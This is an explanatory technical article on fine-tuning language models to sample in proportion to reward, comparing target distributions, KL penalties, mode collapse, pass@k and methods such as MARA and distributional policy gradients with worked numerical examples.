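# Sampling in proportion to reward instead of maximizing it in language model fine-tuning

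## What does it mean to sample in proportion to reward?

Reward-proportional fine-tuning trains a language model to produce each response with a probability roughly proportional to its score. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives scores for them and changes accordingly. Most reinforcement learning of language models instead trains the model to maximize the score. That often raises quality, but it also tends to make the model repeat the same few answers. This lack of variety is a problem when someone wants several drafts to choose from, or when a proof search needs many different attempts because most of them will fail.

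Authors use the phrase "in proportion to reward" for at least three different distributions. Telling them apart requires a little notation.

### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and generating a response means sampling from that distribution. Fine-tuning starts from a frozen reference model, π_ref, and adjusts the weights θ of a copy, called the policy π_θ.

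The reward r(x, y) is a score for a response. It can come from a learned reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, or from a verifier, a program that marks a response correct (1) or incorrect (0). Maximization seeks the policy with the highest average reward and climbs toward it along the policy gradient:

∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)], with y drawn from π_θ

In practice, the trainer samples some responses, scores them, and subtracts a baseline b(x), such as the average score, to get each response's advantage, r − b. It then raises the probability of responses that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to remove the incentive for very large updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced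 group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra model that PPO uses to estimate a baseline and instead computes the baseline from the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt.

### From a score to a distribution

Take any score P(x, y) that is never negative and has a finite, nonzero sum over responses. Dividing by that sum gives a distribution:

p(y | x) = P(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ P(x, y) over all responses y

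Z(x) is the partition function, and p is the target distribution that the model is trained to reproduce. The overall scale of P doesn't affect p, since doubling every score also doubles Z.

Writing a target down is much easier than sampling from it. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that P can score a text but cannot directly produce one. Generating text requires the probability of each next token, which under the target depends on the total score of all possible continuations. Z(x) is the same kind of total, taken over all complete responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of exactly 100 tokens, which is too many to sum directly.

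Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't require computing Z, because it cancels in the ratio, so p(y₁)/p(y₂) equals P(y₁)/P(y₂). If the score is π_ref times some factor, Z is the average of that factor over samples from the reference model, which a trainer can estimate. But the estimate is poor when most of the sum comes from rare responses.

### Four answers and three targets

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. A and B are equally good, but the reference model produces A fifteen times as often as B. C is slightly worse, and D, the most common response, is worthless. The table gives all probabilities in percent.

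| Answer | Reference model | Reward | p ∝ r | p ∝ exp(r/β), β = 0.1 | p ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), β = 1 | p ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 35.7 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 90.7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 35.7 | 46.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| C | 8 | 0.8 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 36.4 | 0.01 |

Literal proportionality, p ∝ r, uses the reward itself as the score. The rewards sum to 2.8, so A and B each get 1/2.8, or about 36 percent, and C gets about 29 percent. B gets the same probability as A because the reference model isn't part of the calculation. The weakness of this target is that it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward keeps the differences between answers the same but raises D's probability from 0 to 15 percent. The definition also fails for negative rewards, which a learned reward model can easily produce.

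Exponentiating the reward, p ∝ exp(r/β), removes both problems. Exponentials are always positive, and adding a constant to every reward multiplies every score by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are divided by Z. The temperature β controls how much a difference in reward affects the probabilities. A's reward is 0.2 higher than C's, so A is exp(0.2/β) times as likely to be sampled, which is about 1.2 times at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 0.1. Some papers use β for the inverse of the temperature, which this report calls η. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sets η to 15, a temperature of 1/15. It also describes its policy as sampling in proportion to rewards, although its stated target is exponential in the reward.

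The reference-anchored target, p ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), multiplies the exponentiated reward by the reference probability. Reward maximization with a KL penalty has this same target distribution. At β = 1 the scores are 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815 for A, 0.054 for B, 0.178 for C and 0.600 for D. They sum to Z = 1.648, and dividing by Z gives the column in the table. D keeps more than a third of the probability despite its zero reward because the reference model produces it so often. At β = 0.1 the reward dominates and D's probability falls almost to zero.

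B does badly in both anchored columns. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why with the ratio in which Z cancels:

p(A)/p(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

A and B have equal rewards, so the exponential is 1 and A stays fifteen times as likely as B at every temperature. Lowering β makes B more likely only relative to answers with lower rewards, such as C. B becomes more likely than C once β falls below about 0.14, and as β goes to zero the target approaches 93.75 percent A and 6.25 percent B.

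That limit is a natural target when a verifier supplies the reward. If the verifier accepts A and B and rejects the others, the target is the reference model's distribution with the rejected answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this filtered target and proves that the anchored target with a 0-or-1 reward converges to it as β goes to zero. For the filtered target, Z is the share of the reference model's responses that the verifier accepts, here 0.32.

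### What maximization does with a tie

Pure maximization does not specify how to divide probability between A and B. A model earns an average reward of 1 whether it always answers A, always answers B, or mixes the two. The starting point and the path of training determine the split.

In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked a 6-billion-parameter model for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The model strongly favored some numbers. PPO with an equal reward for every valid integer taught it to give valid integers, but the skew remained because the expected gradient is zero once all the answers get the same reward. They then trained the model to match the uniform distribution using the GFlowNet method, explained in a later section. The KL divergence from uniform (defined below) fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

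Maximization can also make a skew worse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized policy that picks directly among a few outcomes, each with an adjustable log-score (a logit). Under exact gradient ascent, an outcome's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. In the four-answer example, the average reward at the start is 0.384, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.616. But A's logit rises at 0.185 and B's at only 0.012, because A comes up fifteen times as often. C's logit also rises faster than B's, at 0.033, even though C has a lower reward.

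Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable under this objective, with probability ratios that grow exponentially. They are right about the direction of the drift but seem to overstate its pace for tied answers, because the advantage of A and B shrinks toward zero as the average reward approaches 1. The shrinking advantage also reconciles their analysis with the random-number result, where the drift stops once every response is valid. To prevent collapse, they divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The logit of outcome i then changes at a rate of r_i − p_i·Σr, which is zero exactly when p_i = r_i/Σr. At that point, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the example would end at 36, 36, 29 and 0 percent.

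### Why text needs the reference model in the target

Sampling in literal proportion to reward fails badly over all possible texts, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, although it looks like the fairest of the three targets when there are only four answers.

Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem outside language in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*. They trained a model to propose schedules for running a computation on several devices and scored each schedule by its speedup. When they set the reward equal to the speedup, finding a fast schedule took too many samples to be practical, because slow schedules can far outnumber fast ones. Exponentiating the speedup with a temperature let them concentrate the samples on good schedules. The problem was milder than it is in language because their generator could only build valid schedules, while a language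 model can emit any sequence of tokens.

Text is much harder, as some rough arithmetic shows. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and one string in 10^300 is readable (an illustrative figure), then at β = 0.1 the best text outweighs the worst by a factor of only about 22,000, and nearly every sample from p ∝ exp(r/β) would be gibberish. Making readable text outweigh the gibberish would take a β of about 0.0014. At that temperature C, with its reward of 0.8, would be 10^60 times less likely than A, so the target would give almost no probability to good answers with slightly lower rewards.

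Sampling in literal proportion to reward also fails when the reward comes from a verifier. If the verifier checks only the final number of a solution, ninety tokens of noise followed by the right number get the same reward as a clean derivation. There are far more of these noisy responses than clean derivations, so the model would mostly produce noise.

Multiplying by π_ref solves the problem because all gibberish strings together, however many exist, hold only the small probability that the reference model gives them. Zhu and colleagues start from exp(r/β) and add the reference model as what they call a prior constraint. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the anchored target to write prompts for image generators, and explains the KL penalty behind it as a way to keep those prompts close to natural language.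 It also calls the entire product π_ref·exp(r/β) the "reward" and writes it R, as is common in work on GFlowNets. A policy that samples exactly in proportion to R can therefore be far from proportional to r.

B gets only 6 percent because of anchoring. Anchoring keeps out gibberish by favoring outputs that already had high probability under the reference model, but it also makes correct answers rare if their probability under that model was low.

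### Distance from the target, and mode collapse

Training needs a measure of how far the policy is from the target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes in two directions:

forward KL: KL(p || π_θ) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/π_θ(y)]

reverse KL: KL(π_θ || p) = Σ π_θ(y) log [π_θ(y)/p(y)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two distributions agree, but they penalize different mistakes. With the target p ∝ r from the example, a policy that always answers A has a moderate reverse KL of 1.03, because A has positive probability under the target. Its forward KL is infinite because it never produces B or C, which the target includes. A policy that gives each of the four answers 25 percent has a forward KL of only 0.29, because it covers every answer in the target. Its reverse KL is infinite because it sometimes answers D, which has zero probability under the target.

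This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", labels that Kruszewski and colleagues also use. A mode here is a region of high probability. The labels describe how a policy behaves when it fits the target imperfectly. As Go and colleagues note, a policy flexible enough to represent the target exactly has the same optimum under either direction, and the choice matters when the policy cannot represent the target or when one direction is easier to optimize.

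Mode collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on one or a few of the good responses. It can arise because training falls short of a broad target or because the target itself is narrow. For example, a policy that perfectly matched the anchored target at β = 0.1 would answer A nine times in ten. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that narrow targets are a common cause of collapse in practice, where KL penalties are weak and correct answers all earn the same reward.

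### Pass@k, and what it leaves out

When a verifier is available, the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response is correct with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

and a benchmark reports the average over its problems. Evaluators do not know q, so they draw n responses, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is unbiased, whereas plugging c/n into the formula above gives values that are consistently too low.

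For a single problem, pass@k adds no information to pass@1, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) observes, because q, the probability that one sample is correct, determines both. But when averaged over many problems, two models can have the same pass@1 and different pass@k. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, compare a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but at k = 10 the first model reaches 99.9 percent while the second stays at 50.

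Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calls this pass@k inversion. Suppose training raises a model's success rate per attempt from 50 to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it from 1 percent to zero on another. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5 to 45 percent. Average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent, because a 1 percent success rate was enough to solve the second problem at least once in 92 percent of batches of 256 attempts.

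Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k at large k measures coverage. As k grows, however, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, even by guessing. Dragoi and colleagues describe a probability test set with only 30 distinct answers, on which an untuned model reached a perfect score within 8,192 tries. They propose also reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least some fixed fraction of its tries.

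Pass@k also does not measure how correct responses differ from one another, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes. If A and B are both correct, a policy that always answers A and a policy that alternates between A and B both have a perfect pass@k.

Counting distinct responses would not settle the matter, because every distribution discussed here spreads probability over strings, and one idea can be written as many strings. Suppose B has ten wordings, each with reward 1. Under literal proportionality, each wording gets as much probability as A, so the idea behind B rises from 36 to 85 percent just because it has more wordings. Under the anchored target, the ten wordings share the reference model's 2 percent, so together they still get 6.0 percent at β = 0.1. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by defining probability over outcomes, such as final answers, and estimating it from how often each outcome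 appears in a group of samples. This works when a program can determine which outcome a string leads to, which is much harder for an essay or a story.

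## Does reward maximization with a KL penalty already aim at the same distribution?

Yes, it does if the target is the reference-anchored distribution, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. Of all possible policies, only this one maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty, so training on that objective already trains the model to sample from the target.

### From a penalty to a target

For a single prompt, the objective is

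J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π || π_ref), with y drawn from π

Four steps turn it into a distance from a target (all logarithms are natural):

1. Write the KL divergence as an average over the policy's own samples: J = E[r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)].
2. Take out a factor of −β: J = −β·E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].
3. Combine the last two terms. The sum log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β is the logarithm of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which equals Z·p(y).
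4. Substitute: J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π || p).

The term β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, so raising J always means lowering the reverse KL from the target. This holds for every policy, and the gradients of J and the reverse KL differ only by the factor −β. The maximum is unique because the KL divergence is zero only when π = p. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). A 2019 paper on learning from human preferences had mentioned the optimum without deriving it.

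The four-answer example from the previous section shows the identity at work.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.384 | 0 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Always A | 1 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 0.880 |
| Always B | 1 | 3.912 | −2.912 | 0.609 |
| Target for β = 1 | 0.614 | 0.115 | 0.499 | 0.603 |
| Target for β = 0.1 | 0.993 | 1.040 | −0.046 | 0.889 |

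Each target distribution has the highest score in the column for its own β, and that score is exactly β log Z. At β = 1, always answering A scores lower than the model did before fine-tuning. At β = 0.1, always answering A scores only 0.01 below the optimum, so a policy can be nearly optimal even if it never produces B or C.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the same target as a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, multiplies it by the probability of some observed evidence, and rescales the result to get a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, and the evidence is that the response is good, which has probability exp(r/β). This is a valid probability only if rewards never exceed zero, but subtracting a constant from every reward fixes this without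 changing the target.

In the example, subtracting 1 from each reward gives A and B a reward of zero, so they count as good with probability 1. At β = 1, C counts as good with probability 0.82 and D with probability 0.37. If we draw answers from the reference model and keep each one with its stated probability, we keep about 61 percent of them, and 49.5 percent of those kept are A, the same share as in the target. At β = 0.1, we keep C 14 percent of the times it is drawn and D about once in every 22,000 times it is drawn.

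At β = 1 and with the shifted rewards, the training objective J never exceeds the log of the overall survival rate, and the gap between them is KL(π || p). Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound, and fitting a distribution by increasing it is known as variational inference.

The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the choice of method. Fine-tuning and filtering at generation time are two ways to approximate the same posterior, and a bad result can come from a bad target or a bad approximation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading gives little help in choosing β and doesn't explain why, in some training runs, reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model.

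### Must maximization without the penalty collapse?

Korbak and colleagues also claim that maximizing reward without a penalty unavoidably collapses the model's distribution. Any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward, so the optimal policy always gives the top-scoring response. This would happen even with perfect exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

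The argument correctly describes the optimum when a single response has the highest score, which is usually the case when a reward model outputs real numbers. It is weaker for a verifier, because several responses can tie for the top score. The paper acknowledges that these responses would share the probability, but maximization alone doesn't determine how it is divided among them.

Among policies that are always correct, a KL penalty favors the filtered reference model, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows is the closest to the reference model. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty, which removes this preference. The preference is weak even with the penalty. At β = 0.001, the filtered reference model in the four-answer example scores only about 0.00006 higher in J than a policy that always answers A.

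Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as something that only counteracts a collapse caused by the reward term and needs careful tuning. The identity above shows that the penalty and the reward term balance exactly at p, so the variety a perfectly trained policy keeps depends on how spread out p is.

### What the target looks like at common settings

GX-Chen and colleagues take up this question in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They ask what a perfectly solved training problem would produce, and answer with the ratio formula from the previous section, written here in logarithms for any two responses:

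log [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference model produces both responses equally often, the first term is zero and, for a given β, only the reward gap affects their relative probability. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better response exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely (the paper prints 2.6 × 10^43). In the four-answer example, A's reward exceeds C's by 0.2, so at this β A is about 10^87 times as likely as C. C would effectively never be sampled, although its reward is 80 percent of the maximum.

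Giving every action a nonzero probability doesn't rule out mode collapse, because some of those probabilities can be too small for the actions to be sampled in practice, as with C's probability of about 10^−88. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove, correctly, that the penalized optimum gives every action a nonzero probability, but it then infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

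When two responses have equal rewards, the second term of the formula is zero, which is why A stayed fifteen times as likely as B at every temperature. A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so lowering β cannot raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, two responses are equally likely at exactly one temperature:

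β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

A positive β solves this only if the response with the higher reward is the one that the reference model produces less often. As β falls in the example, A overtakes D at 1.44, C overtakes D at 0.40, and B overtakes D at 0.29. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the condition on a toy policy that chooses among 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model favored the group with the lower reward. By the formula, the preference should switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and 0.10.

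Adding an entropy bonus of weight γ, which rewards the policy for being spread out, makes the target proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+γ))·exp(r/(β+γ)). Setting γ equal to β still leaves A about 3.9 times as likely as B, down from 15 times. But the bonus also flattens the reference model's distribution, which raises the probability of gibberish that anchoring to the reference model would otherwise suppress.

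The paper's title fits graded rewards better than verifiers. With graded rewards and a small β, the objective itself makes the target narrow, because even tiny differences in score concentrate nearly all the probability on the best response. With a verifier, the target is narrow only where the reference model was already narrow, so a reference model that spread probability evenly over correct answers would have an evenly spread target.

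### A penalty in the other direction

Since forward KL has a reputation for covering everything, a natural idea is to reverse the penalty and maximize E[r(y)] − β·KL(π_ref || π). This changes the target itself. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a constant Λ gives r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and therefore

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ exceeds the highest reward and takes the one value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1 the four answers get 85.1, 5.7, 3.4 and 5.8 percent, compared with 90.7, 6.0, 3.3 and 0.01 percent under the usual penalty. A is still fifteen times as likely as B. The main beneficiary is D, the worthless answer, because the forward penalty makes the policy cover whatever the reference model produces, good or bad.

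The forward-penalized objective also doesn't have the same gradient as a forward KL toward some better target. Minimizing KL(h || π) for a fixed distribution h is ordinary supervised training on samples from h. The forward-penalized objective combines supervised training on samples from the reference model with a policy gradient on the policy's own samples. GX-Chen and colleagues show that any h with a matching gradient would have to change along with the policy, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

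A policy needs a larger reward gap to concentrate on one strategy under the forward penalty than under the usual one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers a policy that chooses among solution strategies. It proves that, under the forward penalty, the total probability of all strategies except the best is at most β/Δ times their combined share under the reference model, where Δ is the smallest reward gap to the best strategy. If the reference model uses two strategies equally often, the better one reaches 99 percent when the reward gap is 4.6β under the usual penalty and about 50β under the forward penalty. At β = 0.001, those gaps are only 0.005 and 0.05, so a small difference in reward can put nearly all the probability on one strategy under either penalty.

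Many training runs have used the forward penalty by accident. A popular estimate of the KL penalty for a sampled response is log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1, and its average is the correct reverse KL. Trainers then differentiate this estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this omits part of the true gradient, because changing the policy also changes how likely each response is to be sampled. The gradient of the log term averages to zero, and the gradient of π_ref/π averages to the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π). In the paper's small simulations, policies trained this way converged to the forward-penalty optimum instead of π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z.

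Tang and Munos find the error in GRPO's published pseudocode and in several open-source libraries. The mismatch is worse for long responses, because a penalty applied token by token doesn't match the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that makes the estimator's gradient unbiased. So whether a given GRPO run aimed at the anchored target depends on how its code implements the KL penalty as well as on the stated objective.

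### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

If the target is too narrow, a trainer can change it by changing the reward. Setting r(y) = β·log[q(y)/π_ref(y)] turns π_ref·exp(r/β) into q, for any desired distribution q that the reference model covers. This reward is positive for responses that the reference model produces less often than q would, and negative for those it produces more often. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward, which it calls a log-density correction, to recover a chosen mixture of two bell curves.

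GX-Chen and colleagues apply a correction of this kind only to good responses. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold τ above which a response counts as good. In each batch it takes as the anchor z the good response with the highest reference probability, and replaces the reward with

r̄(y) = r(y), if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), if r(y) ≥ τ

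For every good response y, π_ref(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β) simplifies to the same value, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β). The target therefore gives all good responses equal probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the other responses unchanged.

With τ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B's reward rises by 0.1 × log 15 to 1.27, so the target distribution gives A and B 49.1 percent each and C 1.8 percent. If τ is lowered to 0.8, C also meets the threshold, and all three get a third. MARA thus gives every response that meets the threshold the same target probability, even if some are better than others.

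In their simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a fixed format. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned zero. They trained the model with several random seeds and β values from 0.001 upward. Most runs learned the format. With the ordinary reward, all but one ended up giving a single number every time, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often, and correctness didn't suffer. The result held for both directions of the KL penalty.

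This is good evidence for the remedy but weaker evidence for the diagnosis. The ordinary target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so if the base model favors 1, the target does too. Yet a minority of the collapsed runs settled on 2. Even the runs that settled on 1 gave that answer more often than the target does, unless the base model hardly ever answered 2. The training process must therefore have caused some of the collapse.

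Dymetman found the same kind of overshoot in a toy problem with 27 possible sequences, using exact gradients, so sampling noise could not have caused it. The policy was flexible enough to match the target but still collapsed at small β, because the steep early gain in correctness pushed it toward a single answer. Starting from a policy trained at a larger β greatly reduced the collapse.

### Equal mass or the reference ratio?

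Giving every good response equal probability is attractive when good responses are few and each is worth having. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on chat prompts and on drug design, where a model proposes molecules and chemists want many different candidates. In one drug-design task, with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 6,569 for a leading method. But it scored lower on a measure of how many structurally different groups those molecules covered, with 59 compared with 67 for the leading method.

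Giving every correct string equal probability has the same two faults as sampling in literal proportion to reward, and these faults are worse in language. If solution A has one wording and solution B has ten, B gets 91 percent of the probability of correct answers, leaving 9 percent for A. If the verifier checks only the final number, nearly all of the target distribution is meaningless text that ends in the right number.

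MARA's bonus grows as a string becomes less plausible. Ninety random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average log-probability of −970 or lower, while a clean derivation of the same length might have −45. At β = 0.001, the random string would receive a bonus of about 0.9 on top of its reward of 1. Training would almost never sample such a string, but the bonus also favors any odd wording that passes the check.

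The case for the reference ratio is that it changes the model least. Keeping only A and B in their original ratio gives a KL divergence of 1.14 from the reference model, compared with 1.86 for splitting evenly between them. The reference probabilities also contain information about things the verifier doesn't check, such as readable prose and sound intermediate steps. But they also reflect habits unrelated to quality, such as a preference for 1 over 2. And a researcher may be looking for a rare correct answer, which the reference ratio keeps rare.

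Neither rule is right for every difference between responses. If a program can identify a response's outcome, such as its final answer, the log-density correction can combine the two rules by basing the bonus on the reference model's total probability for that outcome. The wordings of each outcome then keep their reference ratio. A and B would each get half the probability, and B's ten wordings would share B's half. For essays and stories, where outcomes are hard to identify, the reference ratio is the safer default.

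### Where methods with the same target still differ

Two methods can share the anchored target p and still produce different models, partly because they can minimize different divergences from it. The penalized objective minimizes reverse KL, while other methods minimize forward KL or something in between. The choice matters when the policy can't match p exactly, and researchers disagree about how much it matters compared with the shape of the target.

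The source of the samples matters too. A penalized policy gradient normally learns from responses produced by the current policy. If B has a probability of 2 percent, a group of 16 samples contains no B 72 percent of the time. A method that learns from stored responses can train on B more often, but it needs importance weights to correct for where the samples came from.

Estimators of the same gradient can also differ in variance, which is how much they fluctuate from batch to batch. Subtracting a baseline reduces the fluctuation without changing the average. Tang and Munos do this for the KL term by subtracting, from each response's estimate, the average estimate for the other responses in the batch.

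Finally, the effective temperature may differ from the one in the formula. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in its group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for large groups this is equivalent to replacing β with βσ. With 0-or-1 rewards, σ falls from 0.5 when half the responses are correct to 0.1 when 99 percent are, which makes the penalty five times weaker. They also calculate that when a question has two possible answers, one better than the other, GRPO's optimum gives the better one a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, then the default in a widely used training library, this lower bound is 99.8 percent, regardless of how unlikely the better answer was under the reference model.

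Even without this rescaling, the same β has different effects on different prompts. Dymetman calculates the β at which 90 percent of the target's responses are correct. It is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A model that is already right 90 percent of the time needs no training.

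## How does a distributional policy gradient train a model toward a fixed target?

A distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a model on sampled responses, weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the sampler. The target stays fixed during training, so it has to be defined beforehand. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced a method called generation with distributional control (GDC), which first defines the target and then trains the model toward it. The model in that paper generates text without a prompt, so the formulas omit the prompt x until the end of this section.

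### Writing the target down

The first step is to write the unnormalized score P(y), which Khalifa and colleagues call an energy-based model. (The name comes from physics, where P is written as the exponential of minus an energy.) If a program can check each response, the score is

P(y) = π_ref(y)·b(y), where b(y) is 1 if y passes the check and 0 otherwise

This gives the filtered reference model from the first section.

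Some requirements apply only to the whole output. If half of a model's biographies should be about women, no single biography passes or fails. Khalifa and colleagues describe such a requirement with features φ(y), for example 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and a desired average for each feature. The score becomes

P(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …)

with the coefficients λ set so that the averages under p come out as desired.

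For a single yes-or-no feature, λ can be calculated directly, because exp(λ) multiplies the odds. The biography model in the paper's experiments wrote about women 7.4 percent of the time, or odds of 0.08 to 1, so even odds require a factor of 12.5, which gives λ = 2.53. With several features, the trainer draws a large sample from the reference model (20,000 texts in the experiments), reweights it by exp(λ·φ) to estimate the feature averages for any given λ, and adjusts λ by gradient descent until those averages are close to the desired values.

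The two kinds of constraint can be combined, for example by requiring that every answer pass the verifier and that half be B. B's weight is then multiplied by 15 to offset the reference model's preference for A, and the target is 50 percent A and 50 percent B. MARA reached the same even split by adding a bonus to the reward.

Reward maximization with a KL penalty of weight β has exactly the same optimum as GDC if each biography of a woman receives a reward of 2.53β. GDC provides a way to calculate the 2.53 from the desired share of such biographies. In their 2022 comparison of reward maximization with distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximization cannot express a constraint on a whole distribution, because it scores one response at a time. They are right about the constraint, but rewards for single responses can still define the target distribution that results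 from it.

### Why these targets change the model least

Each target is the closest distribution to the reference model that meets its constraints, where closeness means a low KL(c || π_ref) for a candidate distribution c. The proof for the binary target is short. Any c that meets the constraint puts all its probability on accepted responses, and on those π_ref(y) = Z·p(y). Substituting gives

KL(c || π_ref) = KL(c || p) + log(1/Z)

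The second term is the same for every candidate, so the best choice is c = p. The first term explains why, in the previous section, splitting evenly between A and B had a larger penalty than keeping their original ratio.

For constraints on averages, log(p/π_ref) equals λ·φ(y) − log Z. Every candidate that meets the constraints has the same average φ, so it also has the same average of this expression. That average is KL(p || π_ref), and again

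KL(c || π_ref) = KL(c || p) + KL(p || π_ref)

As with tied rewards, biographies of women keep their proportions to one another.

### Fitting a policy to the target

The second step fits a policy to p by lowering the forward KL, KL(p || π_θ). Its gradient is easy to write but calls for samples from p, which nobody can draw directly. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from another distribution q, the proposal, and correcting with a weight:

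−∇KL(p || π_θ) = E[∇ log π_θ(y)], with y drawn from p
= E[P(y)/(Z·q(y)) · ∇ log π_θ(y)], with y drawn from q

The proposal has to give some probability to every response in the target. The algorithm of Khalifa and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Start both the policy and the proposal as copies of the reference model.
2. Draw responses from the proposal.
3. Weight each response by P(y)/q(y) and update the policy to make it more likely in proportion to that weight. Z only rescales the step, so the learning rate absorbs it.
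4. Average the weights to estimate Z. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, a running average can use every sample since training began.
5. Use the same samples and the estimate of Z to estimate the forward KL from the target for both the policy and the proposal. If the policy is closer, copy it into the proposal.
6. Return to step 2.

The cautious rule in step 5 comes from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019), which introduced DPG. They first sampled from the current policy and had trouble getting it to converge, probably because the sampling distribution kept changing. Keeping the proposal fixed until the policy outperformed it on validation data worked much better. They tested DPG on 30-digit binary strings that had to contain a particular pattern. This problem is simple enough to sample from the target directly,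 so they could compare DPG with the ideal method of training on those samples. DPG's cross-entropy on test strings was within 2 percent of the ideal method's on average.

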